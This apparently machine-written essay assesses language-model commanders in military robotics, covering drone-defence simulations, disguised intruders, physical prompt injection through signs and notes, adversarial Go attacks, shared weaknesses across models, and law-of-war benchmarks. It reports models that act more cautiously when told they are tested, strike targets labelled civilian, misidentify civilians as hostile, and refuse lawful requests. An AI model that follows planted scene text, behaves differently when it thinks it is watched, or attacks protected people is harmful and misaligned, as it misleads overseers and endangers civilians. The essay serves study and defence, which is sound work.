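Suppose a commander gives bad orders in 5% of the situations it meets by chance. An opponent who works out what those situations have in common can try to create them every time, and the 5% figure is then a poor guide to how often the commander will lose. At the depot, red might jam the radio just as Blue 3 leaves the yard, or make a working robot look like a wreck. Over several fights, red might also learn how blue reacts and plan around it. A commander that performs well on average can therefore do very badly against an opponent who looks for its worst case.

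### One commander, an auction and four loners

Ullah and colleagues tested how language-model teams cope with failing radios and false information. In their simulation, four flying defenders guard a small region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. The simulation pauses for every model call. A defender that catches an intruder destroys it but can't keep fighting. Each defender sees only a 60-degree wedge of the arena and relies on radio reports for the rest. Both sides use the same low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

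The researchers organised the defenders in three ways. In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to every defender, including itself, and radios the orders. In the auction team, each defender scores its possible tasks with a fixed formula, its model adjusts the scores within set limits, and an automatic auction gives each task to the highest bidder. The independent defenders score tasks in the same way, but each takes the task it scored highest, without an auction.

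Each of the three teams fought once under every combination of 30 starting positions, two numbers of intruders and five network conditions, for a total of 900 fights. When reports were not falsified, an intruder reached the region in 32% of the commander team's fights, 15% of the auction team's and 29% of the independent team's. The commander team's rate was 17 percentage points higher than the auction team's (95% confidence interval: 9 to 24 points). Its 3-point difference from the independent team could easily be due to chance.

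Nearly all of the difference came from fights with four intruders, where intruders got through 53% of the time against the commander team, 23% against the auction team and 54% against the independent team. With two intruders, they got through no more than 10% of the time against any team.

The commander and independent teams failed for different reasons. Even on a perfect network, two or more independent defenders had the same task in 68% of once-per-second checks, while the auction team never duplicated a task. The commander rarely duplicated tasks, but it kept its defenders waiting at their posts. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were to scout, and intruders spent 59% of their time unseen by any defender, compared with 41% against the auction team. Poor tactics therefore explain part of the commander's result, since even on the perfect network it let intruders through in 25% of fights,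 compared with 15% for the auction team.

### What one commander can lose

The table shows how much more often intruders got through when the network was worse than perfect, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Network condition | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered message loss | −2 (−16 to +13) | +2 (−13 to +17) | +2 (−11 to +14) |
| Message loss in bursts | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
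| Falsified reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

The commander team had the largest rise under bursts, false reports and short range, but only the interval for short range excludes zero. The other two rises are suggestive but could be due to chance.

Scattered and bursty loss each removed about 30% of messages on average. Scattered loss did little harm, probably because defenders exchanged messages ten times a second and the next one usually got through. Bursty loss removes several messages in a row, and the paper's settings imply that the bursts lasted about a third of a second on average. A jammer could block a link for far longer, so the test may understate the effect of jamming.

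With short-range radios, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The commander team's network linked all its active defenders 61% of the time, compared with 14% for the auction team's. Ullah and colleagues suggest that the short range still hurt the commander team more because the commander must receive reports and get orders through, while a cut-off defender in the auction team can act on its own scores.

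This makes the commander a single point of failure, meaning its loss can disable the whole team. In the simulation, the next defender takes over if the commander is destroyed, but this doesn't help when the commander is working and its orders don't reach anyone. In one short-range fight, the commander ordered a defender to chase an intruder, but the orders never arrived. The commander was out of action at 32.2 seconds. Its successor began chasing that intruder at 33.0 seconds, and the intruder reached the region at 34.1.

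The same problem weakens jamming as a reason to delegate command. Jamming that cuts the lieutenant off from the robots may also cut the robots off from each other and from the vehicle that carries the model. Giving every robot its own model removes the dependence on that vehicle, but the robots must then divide the work with little or no communication. The auction team coped well, although duplicated tasks reappeared in 27% of its checks when radio range was short.

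In the fights with falsified reports, one compromised defender sent its teammates a wrong position for an intruder. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 fights. An automatic rule, not the model, made that choice by keeping whichever report of an intruder was newer. In each of the other two teams, the same rule put false reports into the corresponding defender's picture in 50 of 60 fights. Unlike a false position in one defender's picture, a false position in the commander's picture can affect every defender's orders. However, the misreported intruder itself got through in only 7 of the 22 fights that the commander team lost under false reports.

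A better rule could compare reports from several defenders before accepting one. Leaving the comparison to the language model would be risky, because models in *WARBENCH* usually followed one of two conflicting reports and ignored the other. But a stronger model did help. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in 4 of 60 fights with false reports, compared with 22 of 60 for the low-cost model. False reports still entered GPT-6.1 Sol's picture of the battlefield in 41 of its 60 fights.

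Limiting what a weak model can decide also helped. When the low-cost models in the auction team could set the scoring weights freely and dismiss intruders, the share of fights in which an intruder got through rose from 15% to 53%. The stronger model did as well with this freedom as the low-cost model did with limits. Each lost 7 of 30 fights on a perfect network with four intruders. The models that a jammed ground robot could run onboard are more like the low-cost one.

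None of these failures came from an opponent looking for weaknesses. A real opponent would choose when to jam and what to lie about, but here the network faults were random, the compromised defender followed a fixed script, and the intruders' models could only choose between attacking and evading.

### Intruders that look like birds

Ullah and colleagues then added a bird and two civilian drones to each fight and gave the defenders' models a picture of every object along with the text. A defender that chased the wrong object and collided with a bird or civilian drone was out of the fight.

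The stronger model lost no defenders to harmless objects, while each low-cost team lost between 3 and 5 of its 20 defenders over five fights. In the auction team, where the stronger model had full freedom over the scoring, its defenders destroyed all 20 intruders, compared with 14 when it acted as commander.

Next, the researchers replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. The photographs were poor disguises, since two of the four show the drone in a person's hand and a third shows it on an office desk. Yet the stronger model now ignored intruders in 59% of its decisions in the auction team and 61% as commander, up from 1% and 16%. Its teams destroyed only 4 and 2 of the 20 intruders, respectively. The text still gave each object's speed, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone in the simulation, but the models did not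 reliably use this clue.

The researchers repeated the test with one added sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The stronger model then ignored intruders in none of its decisions in the auction team and in 25% of its decisions as commander. It destroyed 14 intruders in each role. The low-cost model did not recover, and as commander it still left intruders unassigned in 42% of its decisions.

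The warning worked partly because it named the exact disguise, which a real opponent would not announce. It also made the stronger model more suspicious of real birds in the auction team, where the model dismissed them in 100% of its answers before the warning and 23% after. No defender was lost to a bird, but the equivalent mistake in ground combat could be much worse. A model warned that enemy vehicles may look like ambulances could become more willing to attack real ambulances.

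The disguise tests used only five starting positions, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from 20 intruders destroyed to 4 is hard to dismiss. The simulation also simplifies combat by treating aircraft as points moving in two dimensions, letting them sense opponents without error inside their field of view, and showing the models reference photographs instead of camera images. The findings apply to ground combat only by analogy. Walls and buildings would block radio and sight in ways the simulation does not model, and ground robots usually move more slowly, which would give the team longer to recover from a lost order. The disguise result probably applies to ground combat better than the network results do, because it depends more on how a model interprets a picture than on the speed and spacing of the robots.

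### Words and patterns in the scene

Opponents can use disguises to mislead the model about what is there. They can also place text in view of the camera that the model follows as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because a language model processes its orders and its surroundings through the same network and does not always distinguish between them.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that misleading signs could steer drones and cars controlled by vision-language models. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the attacks' highest success rates were 95.5% against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driverless cars and 68.1% against drones choosing where to land. Most of these tests used simulators or photographs, but printed signs also misled a small robotic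 car driving through a university building. One of the two models tested, GPT-4o, is now old.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured how often misleading notes redirected models planning how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table with one of 20 misleading notes on it and collected 5,670 plans, including some with a harmless note for comparison. The misleading notes redirected 29.4% of plans from Gemini 2.5 Flash (the most affected model), 27.0% from GPT-4o and 5.0% from Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note did not redirect any plans.

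The success rate is roughly the chance that the model's reasoning mentions the note, multiplied by the chance that the model then follows it. For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. Gemini mentioned the notes more often (52.1%) but followed fewer of those it mentioned (56.4%). Qwen had the lowest rates of the three, mentioning 24.2% of the notes and following 20.7% of those. Designers can therefore lower the success rate by keeping the text away from the model or by training the model to give it less weight.

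Both models were misled more often when the operator's command spelled out the full sorting rule instead of just naming a basket. Gemini's rate rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, and GPT-4o's from 19.2% to 31.8%. The researchers suggest this is because the note can overwrite a rule that has been stated. If the same happens with military orders, adding more rules to an AI commander's prompt could make the commander easier to mislead.

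In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model referred to the note in its written reasoning, so a program that scanned the reasoning could raise an alarm. This safeguard would not work if the model skipped the written reasoning to save time.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Having the model use a separate call to check its plan against the original command cut it to 4.1% and 2.9%. Masking all text before the picture went to the model stopped every attack on all three models.

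The commander that Wang and colleagues built in Beijing gets much of the benefit of masking by accident, because software turns the camera view into a flat map before passing it to the model. Writing on signs in the arena cannot reach the model unless the software copies it onto the map. The commander therefore also cannot read signs it should obey, such as one marking a hospital or a minefield. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes a compromise for wearable devices, in which a second model rates each piece of text and software blurs only the suspicious ones. This often cut attacks by more than 80%, but an opponent can try to fool the filter.

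Masking text does not stop attacks that contain no words. Samarakoon and colleagues point to older work in which patterns on a stop sign reliably fooled image classifiers, and Ullah and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle that one classifier consistently classified as a rifle. The natural check is a different kind of sensor, such as radar, because a pattern made to fool a camera will not necessarily fool it.

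Samarakoon and colleagues tested their defences only against notes written without those defences in mind. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had attacking and defending programs revise their methods in response to each other over eight rounds, in one run with driving software and another with a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and by the fifth and sixth rounds the attackers had begun to target the new defence.

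### Training against a player that never changes

The best-studied case of an attacker who keeps adapting comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but it had learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

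Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Extra training on positions that showed the trick. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The retraining took 8% of the computing that the defence had used.
- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a newly trained one won 81% of games for less than 5% of the defender's computing.
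- A different type of neural network. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder to carry out. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when that defender searched eight times as many positions per move. Another attacker, however, still won 42% against a much deeper search. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account from the research institute FAR.AI, also describes the attacks as harder and the defences as incomplete. Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but none of the programs became as robust as a human player.

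Go should have been easy to defend, because the programs were superhuman and the attacker could only make legal moves. But the attackers could run the program as often as they liked and see how it would respond to any position. An enemy army would normally have only a few real fights to learn from, and would see only part of what happened in them. It could come closer to that kind of access by capturing a robot with the model aboard, or if the commander was built on a model that anyone can download, as Wang and colleagues' commander is, with further training.

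Opponents can learn to exploit language models too. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained agents in repeated games about sharing and bargaining. The agents learned to exploit a fixed OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative with greedy partners. Agents resisted exploitation when their training took account of how the other side learns and included games against their own earlier versions. Both players can gain by cooperating in these games, which is rarely true in a firefight, so the same training may not work in combat.

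Wang and colleagues' commander has faced only two opponents, and neither changed its tactics after losing. The examples it learned from also came from rules that a patient opponent could infer. For example, if blue always retreats from a nearby robot it cannot see, red can push blue off the road without firing. Designers could train the commander against a wider range of opponents and update it as the enemy adapts, as Tseng and colleagues propose for Go. They could also vary its choices between equally good plans.

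### People are deceived too

Armies have long used dummy tanks and false radio traffic because these tricks fool human officers. A fair test would therefore show the same disguises to a model and to people, which Ullah and colleagues did not do. Most people would probably notice that a bird on an office desk is not a wild bird in flight, but a lieutenant with a blurred image and two seconds to decide might do no better than the model.

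The Go experiments suggest that people generalise better than models from examples of deception. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can understand KataGo's weakness and easily explain to a novice how to avoid it, yet the program remained vulnerable to new versions of the attack after training on many examples. Similarly, an officer who has seen one dummy tank may start to doubt tanks in general, while a model may learn to recognise only that dummy.

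Another difference is that one trick can defeat every commander running the same model. Suppose 100 robot teams each have their own human lieutenant, and a trick would fool one lieutenant in ten. If the lieutenants react independently, about ten teams fall for it, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in a thousand. If all 100 teams instead use the same model, and the model has a one in ten chance of having the relevant flaw, the average number of teams fooled is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 fail together. The opponent can also keep trying tricks on one team until something works, then use it on the other 99.

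*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises similar earlier theory, which holds that when many institutions use the same model, their errors coincide completely and they lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. This is a little too strong for language models, whose answers vary from run to run. The stronger model ignored disguised intruders about 60% of the time. Even so, an opponent can benefit when only some copies fail.

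Mixing different models should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In the sorting task, one note fooled Gemini every time under two of the three commands and never fooled the other two models, but two other notes had a meaningful effect on all three. Separately built Go programs also shared KataGo's weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. It also cites evidence that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that distillation, or training one model on another's output, can spread weaknesses, and that current robustness tests cannot show whether a group of models shares them.

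How much different models tend to agree is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that their apparent agreement beyond what independence would predict can almost vanish, depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions are included. Two models may fail on the same picture because it is hard. That objection would not apply if an army installed the same model as commander in every vehicle, because the copies would be identical.

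Human officers are not fully independent either, since they attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine. Identical copies are also easier to correct, because a correction for one works for all of them. An army could send the one-sentence warning about the bird disguise to every vehicle within minutes, faster than it could brief its lieutenants. But it would first have to notice the trick, and vehicles cut off by jamming would not receive the warning.

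## Whether a model commander can respect the law of war

So far the depot has held only robots, and an order to attack one was good if it worked. Now suppose that families from a nearby village are sheltering in the east warehouse and that red has soldiers on foot among its robots. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, now limits what the commander may order, and a plan that wins the fight can still be a war crime.

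### What the commander would have to see and judge

The most basic duty is distinction. Rule 1 of *Customary law rules*, a list of rules that bind the parties to a conflict whatever treaties they have signed, allows attacks only against combatants and requires the parties to distinguish them from civilians at all times. At the depot, a model would have to tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a spade in an overhead picture. Clothing and equipment are not always enough to go on, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop, so the model also has to judge what someone has been doing over time. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Wang and colleagues' commander could not follow that rule, because its first model's report does not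 indicate any uncertainty and its second model receives only that report.

Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is likely to hurt civilians as well. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce it (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR 2025*). If a red robot parks against the wall of the east warehouse, the model must estimate how many people are behind the wall, how badly a shot would hurt them, and how much the loss of that robot would matter to red. It then has to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, with no formula for converting one into the other. Geairon (2026) writes that the law also requires parties to anticipate indirect and cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure, so the model should consider who would lose water if a shot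 destroyed the pump by the road.

Precautions include checking the target, choosing a weapon or route that endangers fewer people, giving a warning where possible, and calling off the attack if the situation changes. Calling off an attack is difficult for a commander that decides slowly. Wang and colleagues' commander needed 15 seconds for a decision, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 21 metres in that time. A family could leave the warehouse and reach the road after the image was taken but before the commander gave its order.

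The commander must also spare people who are out of the fight. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, as quoted in *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016), protects people who have laid down their arms or are out of action because of wounds, sickness or detention. Surrender normally requires a clear act that the other side can reasonably be expected to notice. Case Matrix Network, which lists evidence for use in war crimes cases, includes white flags and ceasing fire among the signs of surrender at sea. A model would have to recognise such a sign in a few pixels, and also recognise an unconscious soldier who can't give one.

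Wang and colleagues' arena contains only working robots and wrecks, so it doesn't test any of these duties, and a commander that ignored them all could win every fight.

### Why half the marked fighters could be civilians

A classifier that is usually right can still mark many civilians for attack if fighters are rare. Suppose 1,000 people live around the depot, 1 in 20 is a fighter, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. On average, it marks 47.5 of the 50 fighters and wrongly marks 47.5 of the 950 civilians, so half the people it marks as fighters are civilians.

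The same classifier would look much better in a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, where 95% of the people it marked as fighters would be fighters. To match that around the depot, it would have to mark no more than about 1 civilian in 380 as a fighter, instead of 1 in 20.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. In that case, if the classifier had to mark a person as a fighter twice before an attack, it would mark about 45 fighters and 2.4 civilians. But a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle in one picture will probably look armed in the next. Other information can help more, because someone firing from a window is far more likely than 1 in 20 to be a fighter.

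### Sparing the wrong target, and whoever is next to the right one

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether a vision-language commander can follow the principle of distinction. In its simulation, one model directed four defenders against up to four unidentified contacts, with a reference photograph of each. Each contact had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, 15% of being a bird and 15% of being a civilian drone. Three models played 80 games each. Together they sent a defender after a bird at most once, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sent one after a civilian drone 134 times.

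The settings imply that only about 25 civilian drones appeared in those 80 games, so Gemini must have given repeated orders against the same ones. In one case, its output described a civilian drone as what "appears to be a hostile drone" and gave preserving the defender as the reason to capture it. The order was clear and the reason plausible, so an officer who had not seen the photograph would have had no cause to object. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano made the mistake less often. All three are small, fast models, and larger ones might do better. But the test was also lenient, because the photographs were clear and most contacts were hostile, whereas most people in a town are civilians.

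Identifying bystanders correctly isn't enough to protect them either. In the DARPA-funded *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone in 215 versions of a mission to find and mark targets such as a mobile radar. The drone usually completed the mission and was good at telling bystanders from enemies, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

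The drone's conditions for engaging a target included a confident detection, views from several angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. These help to establish that the object is the right one, but they don't account for people standing beside it. The eleven rules used to train Wang and colleagues' commander don't account for bystanders either.

### Knowing the rules and following them

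Language models answer questions about the law of war fairly well. Johns and colleagues gave 21 of them 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics. Scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the highest. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.9%. It is a text model about the size of the one that reads the map for Wang and colleagues' commander.

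The questions state the relevant facts and mostly ask which rule applies. One describes an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes precautions. A model can choose that answer without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

*WARBENCH* has 136 scenarios from real conflicts and is harder because the model has to detect the legal problem while planning an operation. Its compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans satisfied. The table also shows how often the models named the constraint, how often they refused the task, and how the small models performed after compression to 4 bits.

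| Model | Refused | Named the constraint | Complied | Complied at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% | – |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
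| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% | 7.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The leading commercial models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing aims. The small models often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

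Compression reduced compliance with the law of war more than it reduced decision quality. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost 76% of its compliance score but 41% of its decision-quality score, and the other two small models showed the same pattern. Some of the lost compliance may come from answers too garbled to contain a lawful plan. Either way, an army could not assume that a compressed model would follow the law as well as the original.

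*WARBENCH* concludes that most violations happen because the model fails to notice the constraint, not because it knowingly breaks it. The paper infers this from a correlation between how many constraints a model named and how many it complied with, but stronger models could be better at both. Compliance rose slightly when models reasoned at length, which supports the paper's explanation. The paper suggests a short version of such reasoning, in which the prompt tells the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

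Another remedy would be a second model that checks each order. The researchers' test of their own automated judges gives some idea of how well that might work. Human experts had assessed 27 plans, and the reported percentages imply that they found 14 unlawful and 13 lawful. Using its own legal judgement, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 4 of the unlawful plans and judged 2 of the lawful ones unlawful. With the experts' checklists, it missed 2 unlawful plans and judged all the lawful ones correctly. But preparing each scenario, including the experts' notes, took three to five hours, and a tactical commander would need a checklist general enough to cover unforeseen fights.

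### Strikes on targets labelled as civilian

A model can violate the law of war even when it has been told that a target is civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gave three models a list of targets with names such as "civilian hospital" and "refugee camp", and all three chose some of them.

Drinkall ran 30 simulated air conflicts with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, with one model playing all six nations. Each conflict lasted 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on dual-use sites such as ports and power stations, which an attacker may sometimes lawfully hit. Drinkall counted the strikes of each kind and gave every civilian or dual-use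 target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks and ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation respectively, out of up to 252 actions. These strikes were clustered, averaging about five in the simulations that had any. All three models also chose about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation, with no significant difference between them.

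The average number of expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because six copies of a model were reacting to one another, the rise could reflect retaliation as much as any drift in a single model's choices.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the casualty figures are rough, and that models adapted for military use might behave differently. The models also faced decisions that belong to a government or high command, whereas a tactical commander rarely chooses between a port and a hospital. The results still matter for tactics because they show that a model that labels a target correctly won't necessarily show restraint. At the depot, for example, a model could accurately report the families in the warehouse and still attack it.

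Newer models have had little testing of this kind. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war under various forecasts. Their average willingness, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and all 20 became less willing. Deciding whether to start a war is even further from tactics, but the result bears on how far to trust any legal test.

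The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models. It was the chance of success for 17 of them without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success, while the weight they gave to civilians showed no clear overall increase. Few real tests are labelled so directly, so the effect may usually be smaller. But a model that recognises a legal test may behave more carefully in it than it would in a fight.

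### When the model refuses

Refusal seems a natural safeguard against unlawful orders, and most of the eight models tested in *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) rejected requests that openly violated the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which puts the number of requests at 322, describes this result as encouraging but the ability as brittle. Openly unlawful requests are also the easiest kind to refuse. An unlawful order to attack a warehouse can look ordinary to a model that doesn't know who is inside.

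Models also refuse lawful requests. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). One of the military models refused 96.7%. The veterans had picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary military use. Models rarely refused in Johns and colleagues' test, but the refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may use force and how they should treat detainees.

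Refusal can depend more on a scenario's subject than on the law. In *WARBENCH*, all three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence and dilemmas. *WARBENCH* concludes that refusal is unrelated to compliance with the law of war. That holds among the best models, where Claude Opus 4.6 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.4 Pro and complied more. Across all nine models, though, those that refused more tended to comply more, probably because the large commercial models have had more safety training of every kind.

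A tactical commander that refuses unnecessarily could lose the fight. If the model declines to order an attack just as Blue 3 and Blue 4 leave the yard, they face the red team without support. A refusal also may not stop the shooting. Robots like those in Wang and colleagues' arena attack any opponent that comes within reach, so if the model stopped giving orders, they might keep following the last one and firing. Designers can decide in advance what the robots do when no order arrives. When a model in Acharya and colleagues' simulation repeatedly failed to give a valid answer, the defenders went back to guarding their region until the next decision.

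FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, argue that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, and they aim for no refusals at all. This is reasonable for a model that supplies information, because a person decides what to do with the answer. A human soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but under delegated command no person checks the order before the robots act on it, so training the model never to refuse removes one of the last safeguards against an unlawful attack.

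Neither their benchmark nor Johns and colagues' would detect the loss of that safeguard, because both count every refusal as a failure. A better test would use pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether the warehouse is empty or full of families. It would measure how often the model carried out the lawful order and how often it refused the unlawful one. A model would fail half the test if it refused every order or if it refused none.

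Even a well-designed safeguard works only while the army leaves it in place. Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* argues that building resistance to violence into models is valuable, but that companies cannot guarantee it because a government can take over the technology of companies that object.

### Who answers for the order

Suppose the model orders Blue 3 to fire at a red robot beside the warehouse, and the shot kills a family inside. The lieutenant did not choose the target or see the order. The developers had never heard of the depot, and nobody can put the model on trial. Scholars call this a responsibility gap, a term Drinkall traces to a 2004 paper by Matthias.

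*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models take the initiative and interpret the rules, both of which people used to do. The model might, for example, send a drone for another look or decide when to ask a person for input. If the lieutenant tells it to avoid excessive harm to civilians, the model decides what "excessive" means at the warehouse. The lieutenant is then formally in charge but has exercised little judgement over the attack.

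The usual reply is that whoever deploys a system remains responsible for what it does. Diller and colleagues base their test on US defence principles, one of which requires users to exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. On this view, a lieutenant who sends an unreliable model into a village is as responsible for the result as one who fires an inaccurate rocket at it. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

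Both sides have a point, because someone can be answerable for an attack without being criminally guilty. An army can decide in advance who must investigate a bad attack, explain it and compensate the victims. Criminal guilt, however, usually depends on what a person intended, knew or should have known. A lieutenant who had read a test report like Diller and colleagues' and still used the system among civilians knowingly took a risk. If the model failed in a way that no test had revealed, a conviction would be hard to obtain and perhaps unfair. Good testing therefore narrows the responsibility gap by recording faults that people can more easily be blamed for ignoring.

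The test report must also describe the model installed in the vehicle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system to a responsible legal person and tying its legal review to the exact state of the model, so that a routine check would catch later changes. *WARBENCH*'s compression results show that a review of the full Llama-3.2-3B would badly overstate the compliance of the 4-bit version.

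The same proposal would turn the rules of engagement and the commander's intent into clauses that software applies before each attack. Some kinds of attack would have to pass several officers' separate legal checks. This would show whose rules had allowed the shot. The clauses would work well for fixed limits, such as never firing at a marked hospital. They would help much less with proportionality, because a clause written the day before cannot settle how much harm is excessive at a warehouse that nobody knew was occupied.

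Some of the responsibility could fall on the companies that build the models. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) considers extending international criminal law to the design of such systems. It warns that outsiders cannot verify a company's safeguards without knowing how the company trained the model and whether users can override the safeguards. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) see a risk that states will depend too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. An army that relied on a supplier's assurance that a model complied with the law would find it harder to show that its own officers had been careful.

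Others object to letting a machine make the decision at all, regardless of who is held responsible. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that a machine deciding to kill a person crosses a moral line, and that talk of acceptable risk obscures this. It also repeats the organisation's call for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable. Such a ban might cover a model commander that, given the same picture, orders an attack in one run and a retreat in the next.

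### Would a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

Soldiers also break the law of war. Some shoot too soon under fire because they are afraid or exhausted, and some kill prisoners out of revenge. A model has no fear or desire for revenge. It can also risk a robot to get a clearer view when a soldier might fire first. If models did commit fewer violations, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths.

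However, much of this advantage comes from the robots, and a lieutenant directing Blue 3 from the rear would share it. A model commander should therefore be compared with that lieutenant, except where jamming has cut the link. The absence of fear also doesn't guarantee restraint. Drinkall's models accepted more civilian harm as the conflicts went on, and *WARBENCH* reports that models facing hopeless odds increasingly ignored legal limits.

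There is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. Drinkall notes the lack of a human baseline, and no officers took the *WARBENCH* test either. A useful experiment would give officers and models the same pictures, orders and time limits, in scenes with a few fighters among many civilians and with some soldiers wounded or surrendering. Military lawyers would then grade the decisions without knowing who had made them. They would need to count the lawful attacks that officers and models failed to make as well as the unlawful ones they ordered, because otherwise a commander that never attacked would get a perfect score.

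The experiment would also have to be large. If a model makes no unlawful attacks in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 136 scenarios with no unlawful attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.2%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials with no unlawful attacks. Given Chupilkin's results, the models should also be unable to tell that they are being tested.

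## What simulated victories can and cannot show

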